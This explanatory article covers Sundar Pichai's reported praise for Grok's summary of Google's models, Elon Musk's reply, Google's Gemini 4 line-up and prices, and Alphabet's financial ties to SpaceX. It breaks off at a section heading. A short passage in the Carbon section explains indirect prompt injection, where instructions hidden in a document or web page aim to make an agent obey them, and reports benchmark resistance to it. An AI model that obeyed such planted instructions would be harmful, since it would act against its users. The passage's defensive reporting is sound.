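# Sundar Pichai's praise for Grok's summary of Google's AI models, and Elon Musk's reply

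## The exchange of 13 November 2026 and who was involved

On 13 November 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly praised Grok's candid summary of Google's AI models. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, and it competes with Google's. Musk replied, "Grok is a straight shooter." Google had released a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the day before.

Searches of English-language news and the wider web found neither the posts nor an article that reproduces them. Musk's five words are the only part of the exchange available verbatim. The question put to Grok, the name of whoever asked it, the text of the summary (including its unfavourable points) and Pichai's exact words are missing.

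The gap is a little surprising, because the Indian press follows these two men closely. When Musk replied "impressive" to Pichai's post about another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, NDTV gave the reply its own story, *Elon Musk's One-Word Response to Sundar Pichai's Post On New AI Model*. Hindustan Times covered a similar remark later in November in *‘Impressive work by Google’* (2026) and published *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 5 December. A report of the 13 November exchange may well exist too, perhaps in another language.

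### The two men and their companies

Pichai has run Google since 2015 and its parent company, Alphabet, since 2019. He is closely involved in Google's AI work. In August 2026 he told the teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about a set of changes in a message that Google published as Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory. Google's models and the chatbot built on them are both called Gemini, and the chatbot competes directly with Grok.

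Musk runs the rocket and satellite company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. He bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In 2023 he founded an AI company, xAI, which released the first version of its chatbot, Grok, that November. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX now owns both Grok and the network on which it posts. The main reason Musk gave for the second deal was a plan to put data centres in orbit.

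The name of the AI business has kept changing since. In July 2026, an investor page on the trading platform Webull called it "SpaceXAI" and gave a Nasdaq ticker, SPCX. The keywords for 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026), a Chinese profile of four American AI leaders, describe SpaceXAI as the former xAI. By mid-October, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh was using "SpaceXSI" in *‘Rough and Tumble’ in AI* (2026), where he described Musk as "renaming, rebundling and repricing". All three names appear to refer to the business that began as xAI.

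Google competes with Grok's maker but has also invested in SpaceX, which now owns Grok. SpaceX announced in January 2015 that Google and the fund manager Fidelity had together invested $1 billion for just under 10 percent of the company. Any of those shares that Alphabet still holds now give it a small stake in Grok.

### How Grok answers in public

People can talk to Grok privately in its app or on its website, as with other chatbots. On X, they can also mention @grok in a post, and the account replies publicly underneath.

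In rough outline, the public route starts when software detects the mention and passes the post to the model, together with the conversation above it. The model also receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any user's question. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* explained when that version came out in July 2025 that Grok has live access to the internet and draws especially on data from X, so it can look things up before it answers. The answer is then posted as a reply without an employee approving it first.

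A Grok post is not a statement by Musk or his company, although the company chose the model and wrote the system prompt. The user's wording also has a large influence on the answer. Asking for "an honest summary" of Google's models will probably produce a blunter answer than asking which one to buy, and asking for a roast will produce mockery. The same question can also produce different answers when asked twice.

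### The question and the summary

Someone presumably asked Grok for the summary, since the account normally posts in answer to users. A user may also have got the text in a private conversation and posted a picture of it. That would make it harder to judge how candid Grok was, because a picture can leave out the user's question and any instruction to be harsh, whereas anyone can see the question behind a public reply.

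A summary of the Gemini 4 models on sale on 13 November would have covered three of them, Hydrogen, Carbon and Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu introduced Hydrogen the day before in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), describing it as fast, cheap to run and "our daily driver for agentic workflows". (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.) Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) listed it beside the earlier Carbon and Argon, each with a different role. Gemini 4 Neon was not yet out, as Hindustan Times put its launch two weeks before 5 December.

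Comparisons of this kind use a small vocabulary:

- A token is the unit of text, often a piece of a word, in which models read and write. Companies charge by the token, and they also count tokens to show how much use a model gets. Google reported 100 trillion for Neon in its first two weeks.
- The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. It limits how long a document or a conversation the model can work with.
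- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people compare models by score. When xAI launched Grok 4, for instance, it pointed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. The Decoder gave the scores without external tools as 25.4 percent for Grok 4 and 21.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

It is unknown whether Grok's summary mentioned prices, context windows or scores. If it covered Hydrogen, Grok would have had to look up facts about the model, which had been public for only a day or so, too short a time for them to have entered Grok's training. The material available by then was mostly Google's own announcement, the first news stories and early reactions on X, so any criticism of Hydrogen in the summary would have rested on very little independent testing.

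### The compliment and the reply

Pichai might have meant that Grok had its facts right, that he liked its frankness, or just that the post was funny. Without his words, nobody can settle this. The little evidence there is favours frankness, since the summary is recorded as candid and Musk replied as though Pichai had praised its honesty. Praise for Grok's candour would not confirm what it wrote, because a candid answer can still get facts wrong.

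Pichai may also have agreed with some of the criticism. According to Webull, he acknowledged in July 2026 that Google had room to improve in agentic coding (programming done by AI agents), where rivals had gained momentum. Since he had already told investors this, he would have had little reason to mind if Grok said the same. But it is a guess that Grok mentioned this weakness.

Musk replied that "Grok is a straight shooter", an American idiom for a person who speaks honestly and directly. The summary covered only a competitor's products, but his reply was a claim about Grok in general. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* described him as promoting Grok for "giving straight answers without sugarcoating", and a compliment from the head of Google was a good occasion to repeat the pitch. Musk had earlier called Carbon "impressive", but this reply doesn't comment on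 Google's models. It leaves open whether he agreed with anything in the summary or had read it closely.

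## Google's Gemini 4 models in November 2026

Google had three Gemini 4 models on sale on 13 November 2026. The top model scored about one point higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a well-known outside index, which put Google back among the leaders. A candid summary would also have included some less flattering facts. Google had caught up late, and Argon used more than twice as many tokens per task as the OpenAI model whose score it matched. Hydrogen, the cheapest of the three, scored higher than Argon, whose price was about to double.

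### The delay before Gemini 4

In July 2026 Google's position looked much weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, reported that analysts on Alphabet's quarterly earnings call asked why the next Gemini model had been delayed and whether Google had lost the frontier (the level of the most capable models) to OpenAI and Anthropic. Pichai answered that Google was still at the frontier in many respects. On the same call, he conceded that coding was one of the areas "where we've acknowledged we need to improve", an admission Stanciuc called "unusually candid" for Google.

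The late model was Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to Southern (2026), in *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*, Pichai looked past it on the same call and said that Google needed Gemini 4 for the next frontier. Gemini 3.5 Pro seems never to have gone on sale before Gemini 4 arrived. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Argon as Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months, and named Gemini 3.1 Pro as the one before it. (Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models.)

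Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. In September, Google's flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30, and its newer small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 41. Both were far behind OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 52.

### Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a frontier model for real-world coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. Only selected users could try it until the general release on 13 October. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quoted a Reuters report that described the release as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays and a leadership shakeup at DeepMind.

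Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), which follows Google's own announcement closely, sets out who could use it:

- Developers and businesses got it through the API, the interface by which their own software sends requests to the model.
- Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans got it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in the manner of a chatbot.
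- Ultra subscribers also got it in Antigravity, Google's application for programming with agents.

The introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and was due to double to $4 and $20 on 1 December. Google took 95 percent off the input price for cached tokens, which the model has recently processed and does not need to process again, such as the earlier part of a long conversation.

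Google's claims for Argon focused on the weakness Pichai had admitted. The company reported that its software engineers submitted over 35 percent more agent-written code when they used Argon in Antigravity, and rolled back (withdrew) nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome browser team used the model to untangle an old folder of about 6 million lines of code, and finished months of work in weeks. These are Google's reports about its own staff and product. The fall in rollbacks is the more useful number, since an agent can easily produce more code without improving its quality.

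Google also said that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which covers work in finance, coding, law and tax. Artificial Analysis placed it among the leaders too, with a score of 53 on its index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point above GPT-6.1 Sol. The company attributed the improvement over earlier Gemini models to fewer invented facts and better performance as an agent.

Argon's main known weakness was its high token use. It averaged 62,000 output tokens per task in those tests, against 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. With the introductory discount, a task cost $1.99 on Argon and $3.26 on Astra. At full price, the same task would cost $3.98 on Argon, about a fifth more than on Astra. Even with the discount, Argon cost 2.7 times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only one point less.

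Long answers also take time. ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) reports a speed of about 105 tokens per second through Google's cloud service in mid-October, after a 2.2-second wait for the first token. At that rate, 62,000 tokens take nearly ten minutes.

### Carbon

Carbon followed on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it "our strongest model" and stressed cybersecurity and long tasks. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an entry in a software directory, Google built the model for long-running engineering work, such as tracing a subtle bug through a large codebase and repairing it. In security work, Carbon looks for vulnerabilities, checks whether an attacker could exploit them and writes the fix.

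Most people could not use the model at first. Google gave it to a group of cyber defenders and planned to widen access gradually through its Fairwind Program for trusted partners, presumably because a model that finds software vulnerabilities is also useful to attackers. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. It promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date, and TrustList advised buyers to plan on using Argon in the meantime.

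That advice was out of date within two weeks. On 10 November, three days before Pichai praised Grok's summary, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. A chatbot that relied on the October coverage could easily have told people that they couldn't get Google's best model, and they would have had no reason to doubt it.

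Google announced the same prices for Carbon as for Argon, $2 and $10 during an introductory period and $4 and $20 afterward. As of October, Google had not said when Carbon's introductory period would end.

Google published several security results with the launch. Carbon scored 88.2 percent on SEC-bench Pro, 54.8 percent on ExploitGym and 71.0 percent on CWE-bench. Google ran these three tests without guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so customers may get less help from Carbon with the same tasks. In an internal test, Carbon wrote secure code about twice as often as Argon. No indirect prompt injection attack succeeded against Carbon on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page in the hope that an agent will obey them. Attacks outside the benchmark could still succeed.

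Outside testing supported the claim that Carbon was very strong. Artificial Analysis gave it 59 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 5.5 there. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026), an engineer's comparison from mid-November, gives Opus 5.5 a score of 58. A one-point lead on a composite index is too small to predict which model will do better on a given job.

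With Carbon's general release, Google added a command to Antigravity, /swarm, which sets a team of agents to work in parallel on a very large programming task. Users launched tens of thousands of swarms within a couple of days. But in Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*, the Antigravity team warned that running a frontier model with several agents on every routine step slows the work and uses up a subscriber's quota. Hydrogen was partly intended to address this problem.

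### Hydrogen

Hydrogen followed on 12 November. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Fernandez, 2026) describes it as an adaptation of Carbon for agents that must decide and act quickly. It fills the role of the Flash models, although Google dropped "Flash" from the name. Google recommended Carbon and Argon for long, difficult reasoning, and Hydrogen for everyday coding, tool calls and high-volume work. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) placed it in a "workhorse tier" beneath the other two.

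#### Access

Unlike Argon and Carbon, Hydrogen was open to everyone from the first day. 钛媒体's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen来了，所有人都能用* ("Gemini 4 Hydrogen is here, and everyone can use it") reports that paying users of the Gemini app could select Hydrogen by hand, while free users got it through the app's automatic model selection. "Free access" was therefore correct, although free users could not choose Hydrogen themselves.

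Google also put the model into AI Mode in Search worldwide, in every language AI Mode supports. Robby Stein, who runs the search product, called it the largest model upgrade in Google Search's history. The upgraded search is meant to handle long, muddled or misspelled questions better, and can answer with a table or an interactive tool where that helps. Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster, lower-cost model* (2026) also lists Google AI Studio, the API, Gemini for Business and the paid tiers of Antigravity as places where people could use the model.

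#### Price and limits

TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) lists Google's prices as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed the same prices for Google's own services on the morning of 13 November, and $1.65 and $8.25 for processing in the European Union.

The price varies with how soon the customer needs the answer. Google charges half the standard rate for its Batch and Flex services, while Priority, for requests that can't wait in a queue, costs $2.70 and $13.50. Cached input costs $0.075 per million tokens. The API also has a free tier, but Google may use data from it to improve its products. If an agent uses Google Search, Google charges $14 per thousand search requests after the first 5,000 free ones each month.

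Hydrogen has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, according to Fernandez, who cites the technical description Google DeepMind published with the model. Each answer is limited to 65,536 tokens by default, but developers can raise the limit. The model accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files but produces only text.

Developers can also choose among four thinking levels: low, medium, high and xhigh. The level controls how much the model reasons in writing before it answers. Higher levels usually take longer and cost more, even if the final answer is short, because the model writes more reasoning and Google bills it as output.

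#### Google's claims

Google said that Hydrogen completes tasks 2.5 times as fast as its previous model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, follows instructions better and invents facts over 80 percent less often. The speed claim applies to the default thinking level, high, and doesn't establish that Hydrogen is faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. ModelIndex.ai, which had measured Argon's speed, listed prices for Hydrogen on 13 November but no speed for Google's services.

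Google compared Hydrogen with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on benchmarks, and the results were good but mixed. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of complicated knowledge work, Hydrogen scored 71.6 percent, against 69.8 for Terra and 60.4 for Sonnet. On Vending-Bench 2, which has a model run a simulated business over a long period, Hydrogen finished with $14,549, more than either rival.

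The coding results were less clear. Hydrogen led on one of the two coding tests, SWE-sweep, with 13.5 percent, a low score that suggests the test is very hard for all three models. On the other, Terminal-Bench 4.1, it scored 57 percent, well behind the 63.9 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet. Coding was the weakness that Pichai had named in July. A candid summary on 13 November could have included the Terminal-Bench gap without any outside testing, because the figures were Google's own.

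#### Outside measurements and criticism

Some outside test scores were available by the morning of 13 November, Beijing time, when 钛媒体 published an article that included results from Artificial Analysis. Hydrogen scored 51 at the high thinking level and 54 at xhigh. Argon scored 50 on the same list, down from 53 in September, most likely because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between.

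So the cheaper "workhorse" had overtaken a model that Google placed above it. Users noticed at once, and 钛媒体 found some of them asking under Google DeepMind's launch post what Argon was still for. Grok has access to X, so it could probably have found the question easily.

The result is a bit less dramatic than it sounds, because Google's claim of 2.5 times the speed applies to the high setting, where Hydrogen led Argon by one point. Its clearer, four-point lead came at xhigh, where the model does more reasoning and presumably gives up some of its speed and low cost. A summary that put "54" and "2.5 times faster" in the same sentence would have combined figures from different settings.

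Even at xhigh, Hydrogen still trailed the best models, Carbon by five points and Opus 5.5 by four. Aleinikov weighs this gap against the price of Opus 5.5, which is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, about 2.7 times Hydrogen's rate. That would make Hydrogen an easy choice for plenty of routine work, provided it gets the work right. One user quoted by 钛媒体 objected that repeating a task after a fast wrong answer can cost more than getting one slow correct answer.

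Another early user was delighted to build a three-dimensional graphics project in under two hours, using only 5 percent of the weekly allowance on his $20 Pro subscription. This is weak evidence of the model's speed, because it was one person's project and rendering the images took nearly 80 percent of the time.

Two further drawbacks were reported only after the exchange, so it would be unfair to fault the summary of 13 November for leaving them out. On 16 November LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) judged Hydrogen a good replacement for 3.8 Flash but criticised it for using too many tokens. LeMagIT blamed the model's written reasoning, which had become easier to read in exchange. Argon had the same fault in September, so Google doesn't seem to have fixed it. The second drawback is that Hydrogen may not be available for long. Fernandez notes that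 by 18 November Google Cloud classed it as a model with short-term availability, though it had announced no retirement date. He advises developers to build their products so that they can replace the model without rewriting everything.

### How Orchestrator combines the models

Google added an option called Orchestrator to Antigravity at the same time as Hydrogen. A user picks it from the same menu as the individual models, and the software then divides the work between Carbon and Hydrogen.

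Programs that choose a model for the user existed before. Google describes a common type, the static router, which estimates a task's difficulty from the first request and sends the whole task to the cheapest model likely to manage it. This works badly for agents on long jobs, because a task that looks simple can lead to a hard problem an hour later, after the router has already chosen the model.

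Orchestrator can change models in the middle of a task, in either direction. 钛媒体 gives Google's example of the steps:

1. Carbon analyses the task and makes a plan.
2. Hydrogen edits the code, updates the other software it depends on and runs the tests.
3. If something unexpected goes wrong, the work returns to Carbon, which looks at the problem again and adjusts the plan.
4. Hydrogen carries on from there.

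The user doesn't have to switch models by hand. In Google's internal tests, Orchestrator succeeded nearly as often as Carbon alone, used 24 percent less of the subscriber's quota on average and finished 19 percent sooner. "Nearly as often" could still mean a noticeable number of extra failures, and the savings depend on the mix of tasks Google tested. They would be smaller for a job that is hard throughout, because Hydrogen could do little of the work.

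At launch, only Ultra subscribers could use it. Smith (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision*, raises another concern, which is who chooses the model. A software team pays for the work and is responsible for its quality, so it may want to know or choose which model handles each step.

### The older models and the whole line-up

Google also kept older models on sale. In October, Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) listed three current Flash models, Gemini 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6, each at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. It also listed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous flagship, at $2 and $12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro was poor value, since Argon cost no more for input and less for output, and had scored 23 points higher in September.

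3.8 Flash cost exactly half as much as Hydrogen, which was a strong reason not to move to Hydrogen immediately. On 1 January 2027, however, the price of 3.8 Flash would rise to $1.50 and $7.50, the same as Hydrogen's. After that, as TrustList points out, a buyer's choice would depend on which model finishes the job in fewer tokens.

The table shows the line-up on 13 November. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with input prices first. The scores are from Artificial Analysis, and the September scores are not directly comparable with the rest.

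| Model | General release | Intended for | Access | Price | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Cybersecurity and the longest, hardest tasks | Developers, businesses and consumers | $2 / $10 at first, then $4 / $20 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Difficult coding, professional and security work | API; Pro and Ultra subscribers | $2 / $10 to 30 November, then $4 / $20 | 50 |
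| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | Everyday coding and fast agents | Everyone, including free users of the app | $1.50 / $7.50 | 51 (high), 54 (xhigh) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Before Gemini 4 | Fast, cheap work | API | $0.75 / $3.75 to 31 December, then $1.50 / $7.50 | 41 in September |
| Gemini 3.7 and 3.6 Flash | Before Gemini 4 | Fast, cheap work | API | $0.75 / $3.75 in October | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before Gemini 4 | Former flagship | API | $2 / $12 for prompts up to 200,000 tokens | 30 in September |

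### What a task costs

Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 while repairing a fault in a large program. It can read more tokens than the context window holds because it sends many separate requests. Each request includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results, and the total counts the same material every time the agent sends it again.

On Hydrogen, the input costs 2 × $1.50 = $3.00 and the output 0.2 × $7.50 = $1.50, for a total of $4.50. On Argon, at the 13 November price, the input costs $4.00 and the output $2.00, for a total of $6.00. From 1 December the Argon total would be $12.00, the same as for Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices Aleinikov gives. If Gemini 3.8 Flash could do the job at all, it would cost $2.25 until the end of the year.

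Caching greatly reduces the cost of this kind of work because so much of the input is repeated. If 1.5 million of the 2 million input tokens qualify for the cached rate, they cost about 11 cents on Hydrogen instead of $2.25, and the whole task costs about $2.36. On Argon, the total falls to $3.15. A customer who can wait could instead use the Flex service, which halves Hydrogen's cost without caching from $4.50 to $2.25.

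These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they probably won't. In November Hydrogen was a quarter cheaper than Argon per token, so it would lose its price advantage if it needed a third more tokens. From December it could use over two and a half times as many tokens as Argon and still be cheaper. The cost per finished task, which Artificial Analysis reported for Argon, is therefore a better guide than the price list.

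### Neon, five days later

Any summary from 13 November was out of date by 18 November, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, announced a fourth model, for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places it between Hydrogen and Carbon. The model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, has a context window of a million tokens and is available only to paying customers. Google again held back a version for security work and gave it to trusted defenders first.

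Google said Neon beat Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in most of the tests the company listed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026). AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) lists Neon's Intelligence Index score as 61, third among all models. Google also said a task costs 32 percent less on Neon at its default level than on Carbon.

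It isn't clear that Neon is weaker than Carbon. Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026) ranks Neon just below Carbon in performance, but Neon scored 61 at the xhigh level, higher than Carbon's 59 in October. Carbon's score may come from a lower setting or an earlier version of the index.

Neon's arrival hurt Argon more than any other model. Hydrogen was already cheaper than Argon, and Neon was too once Argon's discount ended on 30 November. The task in the example costs $9.00 on Neon and $12.00 on Argon.

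## What Pichai and Musk have said publicly about each other's AI

In February 2024 Musk attacked Google's AI as racist. The known public remarks between him and Pichai since July 2025 have been polite, and most of them are Musk's. Google's financial ties to SpaceX don't explain the change on their own, because Google already owned part of SpaceX when Musk attacked its AI, and the compliments began nearly a year before Google agreed to rent computers from SpaceX.

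### From attacks to congratulations

Musk attacked Google over Gemini's image generator. Users had found that it drew people of varied races even when this was historically inaccurate, such as in images of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. Musk wrote on X that the affair had exposed the company's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". He also said that a senior Google executive had phoned him, talked for an hour and promised to fix the bias.

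IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks Silence On Google's New Gemini 3 AI* quotes Musk as blaming the "woke mind virus" for killing Western civilisation and adding that Google "does the same thing with their search results". Pichai conceded part of the criticism in a memo to staff that soon leaked, writing that some of Gemini's answers had shown bias and calling this "completely unacceptable".

Pichai gave the first known compliment. When xAI released Grok 4 on 10 July 2025, he wrote, "Congrats on the launch, impressive progress!", according to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing. Two weeks later he posted about Alphabet's "great quarter", and Musk replied "Impressive", praising the company's results without mentioning Gemini.

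PPC Land also mistakenly counts a 21 July post as congratulations from Pichai to Musk. The text it quotes congratulates Google DeepMind, whose system had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Musk's first known positive comment about Gemini itself came on 18 November 2025. Pichai had marked the release of Gemini 3 by posting "Geminiii", and Musk replied "Congrats". IBTimes UK, which reproduces both posts with their dates, suggested that Musk might have meant respect, sarcasm or competitive restraint, but the one-word reply is too short to tell which.

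### Musk's praise for Gemini 4

Sarcasm became a less likely reading as the compliments added up in the autumn of 2026. Musk replied "Impressive" to Pichai's post launching Carbon, NDTV and the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported. He replied within about two days of the launch on 28 October.

On 25 November Hindustan Times reported a slightly longer remark from Musk, "Impressive work by Google", in response to Pichai's update on Neon, which had been out for a week. According to Khabar, a Yemeni news agency, Pichai said in the update that daily processing on Antigravity had grown by 82 percent compared with the previous model. Khabar also reports that Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said Neon had processed more than 120 billion tokens on Perplexity's service within days.

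Khabar treated Musk's remark as a judgment of the model's performance, whereas Hindustan Times described him as congratulating Google on the model's reception. The second reading fits better because Pichai's figures were about demand. Musk praised Neon again in early December, after Pichai announced that it had processed 100 trillion tokens, and Hindustan Times again presented this as praise for a milestone. A model can be popular because it is cheap or easy to get, so neither remark is good evidence of how good Musk thinks Neon is.

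### How the exchange of 13 November differed

In all these earlier and later cases, one man congratulated the other on his company's good news. On 13 November, Pichai instead complimented an answer from a rival's chatbot about Google's products.

Praising a candid summary is more unusual than congratulating a competitor on a launch, which doesn't require an opinion of the product. It suggests that Pichai had read the summary and thought at least some of its criticism was fair, or that he wanted to appear open to criticism. The praise may also have been useful to him, because Hydrogen had come out the day before and readers may believe something positive about Google more readily from a competitor's chatbot than from Google's own announcement.

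Musk's reply also differed from the other cases, in which he gave Google some credit. Like Pichai, he praised Grok, and he didn't compliment Google in return, so his "straight shooter" reply doesn't belong among his kind remarks about Gemini.

Without that reply, the list has five polite remarks from Musk to Google and two from Pichai about Grok, made sixteen months apart. The real imbalance may be smaller, because newspapers write stories about one-word replies from Musk and could easily have ignored similar replies from Pichai.

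### Respect and publicity

Neither man is known to have explained why he made these remarks. Customers, investors and employees could read their posts, which may not reflect what either man thinks in private. "Impressive", for example, could have expressed admiration for Carbon or a wish to please a customer.

Still, there is decent evidence that Musk's praise reflected respect. Carbon ranked at or near the top of the field in outside tests, so he had a real achievement to admire. He had also insulted Google when he thought badly of Gemini, which makes his later praise a bit more believable.

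Musk's replies turned Pichai's product announcements into news. IBTimes UK built an article around his "Congrats", and Khabar put his praise in its headline about Neon. This gave Google extra coverage and also benefited X, which belongs to Musk's company and was the only place people could follow the two famous executives' conversation first-hand.

The replies attracted attention, but that doesn't show that either man wrote them for that reason. Musk, who sells Grok, also took a small commercial risk by telling potential customers that Gemini was impressive. Publicity better explains his reply on 13 November, which promoted his own product.

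### Alphabet's shares in SpaceX

Alphabet invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015 and still held a large stake in November 2026, which gave it an indirect stake in Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) reports that Google owned 6.11 percent of the company at the end of 2025. SpaceX disclosed the figure in Alaska, where companies must name any holder of 5 percent or more.

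SpaceX then went public in June 2026. According to a Reuters analysis in BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion* (2026), Alphabet held 551.2 million shares at the end of that month, worth about $94.2 billion, by far the most of any institution that had filed a report. Tolomia (2026) put the stake at roughly 6 percent.

The most recent count before the exchange is slightly higher, at 555,043,560 SpaceX shares. Alphabet reported this end-of-September figure in a filing of 6 November, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026). Jornal 24 Horas' *Alphabet revela aquisição de participação de US$ 547,9 milhões na Qualcomm* (2026) also describes it as an increase from 551.2 million. The stake had nevertheless lost value. All the holdings in the filing were worth $88.3 billion, so the SpaceX shares must have been worth less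 than that, or under $160 each, compared with $170.86 at the end of June.

A quarterly filing gives the position on one day, so Alphabet could have sold shares in October or early November, but it was very unlikely to have sold them all. In July, *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares* (Dina, 2026) noted that restrictions on selling covered most of the stake. According to Tolomia, $80 billion of the stock was under short-term restrictions and another $14.1 billion was restricted through the third quarter of 2027. At the June share price, that $14.1 billion comes to about 82 million shares that Alphabet would still have been unable to sell on 13 November.

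Alphabet's stake in SpaceX is big enough to affect its profits. In the second quarter of 2026, investment gains made up $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share, Fortune (2026) reported on 22 July. Most of the gains came from SpaceX and Anthropic, though Fortune couldn't tell how much each had contributed. At the September valuation, a 1 percent rise in SpaceX's share price would have been worth up to $880 million to Alphabet.

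So Pichai had a financial reason to want Grok to do well, even though it competes with Gemini. But that is a weak explanation for his compliment, because one friendly post about a chatbot was unlikely to move the price of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and losing Gemini customers to Grok would hurt Google directly.

Google's stake in SpaceX explains Musk's behaviour even less well. Google had owned the shares for nine years when he called its AI racist, so the stake evidently didn't restrain him.

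### Google as a customer of SpaceX

The two companies also had a computing contract. SpaceX announced on 5 June 2026 that Google would pay it $920 million a month for computing power until June 2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The article says the full payments start in October 2025, which must be a mistake for October 2026, because the 33 months from then to June 2029 come to just over $30 billion, matching the total it reports.

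Google rented access to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, from Grok's maker. It told The Next Web that this was a "short-term, timely agreement" to provide "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, because demand had been higher than expected.

The contract mattered much more to SpaceX than to Google. At the full rate, it brings SpaceX $2.76 billion a quarter, equal to more than a third of the $7.6 billion the company earned from AI in the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. It costs Google about $11 billion a year, around 6 percent of the $180 billion that The Next Web says Google spends annually on infrastructure.

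SpaceX could also lose the business fairly soon. SmokingJoe (2026) copied a passage from SpaceX's filing into a post on the forum Free Republic, *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. The passage allows either company to leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. A forum post is a poor source for a contract, but the fee and the end date match the newspaper report. If Google gave notice on 1 January 2027, it would pay some $5.5 billion, for only about six months at the full rate. Musk therefore had a good reason to stay on friendly terms with Google in the last weeks of 2026.

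It isn't confirmed that Google was paying the full fee by November. The Straits Times reported that Google could end the contract if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, with a one-month grace period. Gerut's article of 20 October still listed the reported Google deal among the sources of SpaceX's AI revenue, which suggests the contract was still in place.

The contract probably doesn't fully explain Musk's compliments, because he wrote "Impressive" about Alphabet's results in July 2025 and "Congrats" about Gemini 3 that November, before the deal existed. He commented more often once the full payments were due to begin, with three known compliments between late October and early December 2026. But Google also released three new models between 28 October and 18 November, so there was more to comment on.

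### How Musk treats other rivals

Musk is less polite to some competitors. Comparing how he treats Anthropic and OpenAI is a rough way to test whether he praises companies for the quality of their models or because they are good customers.

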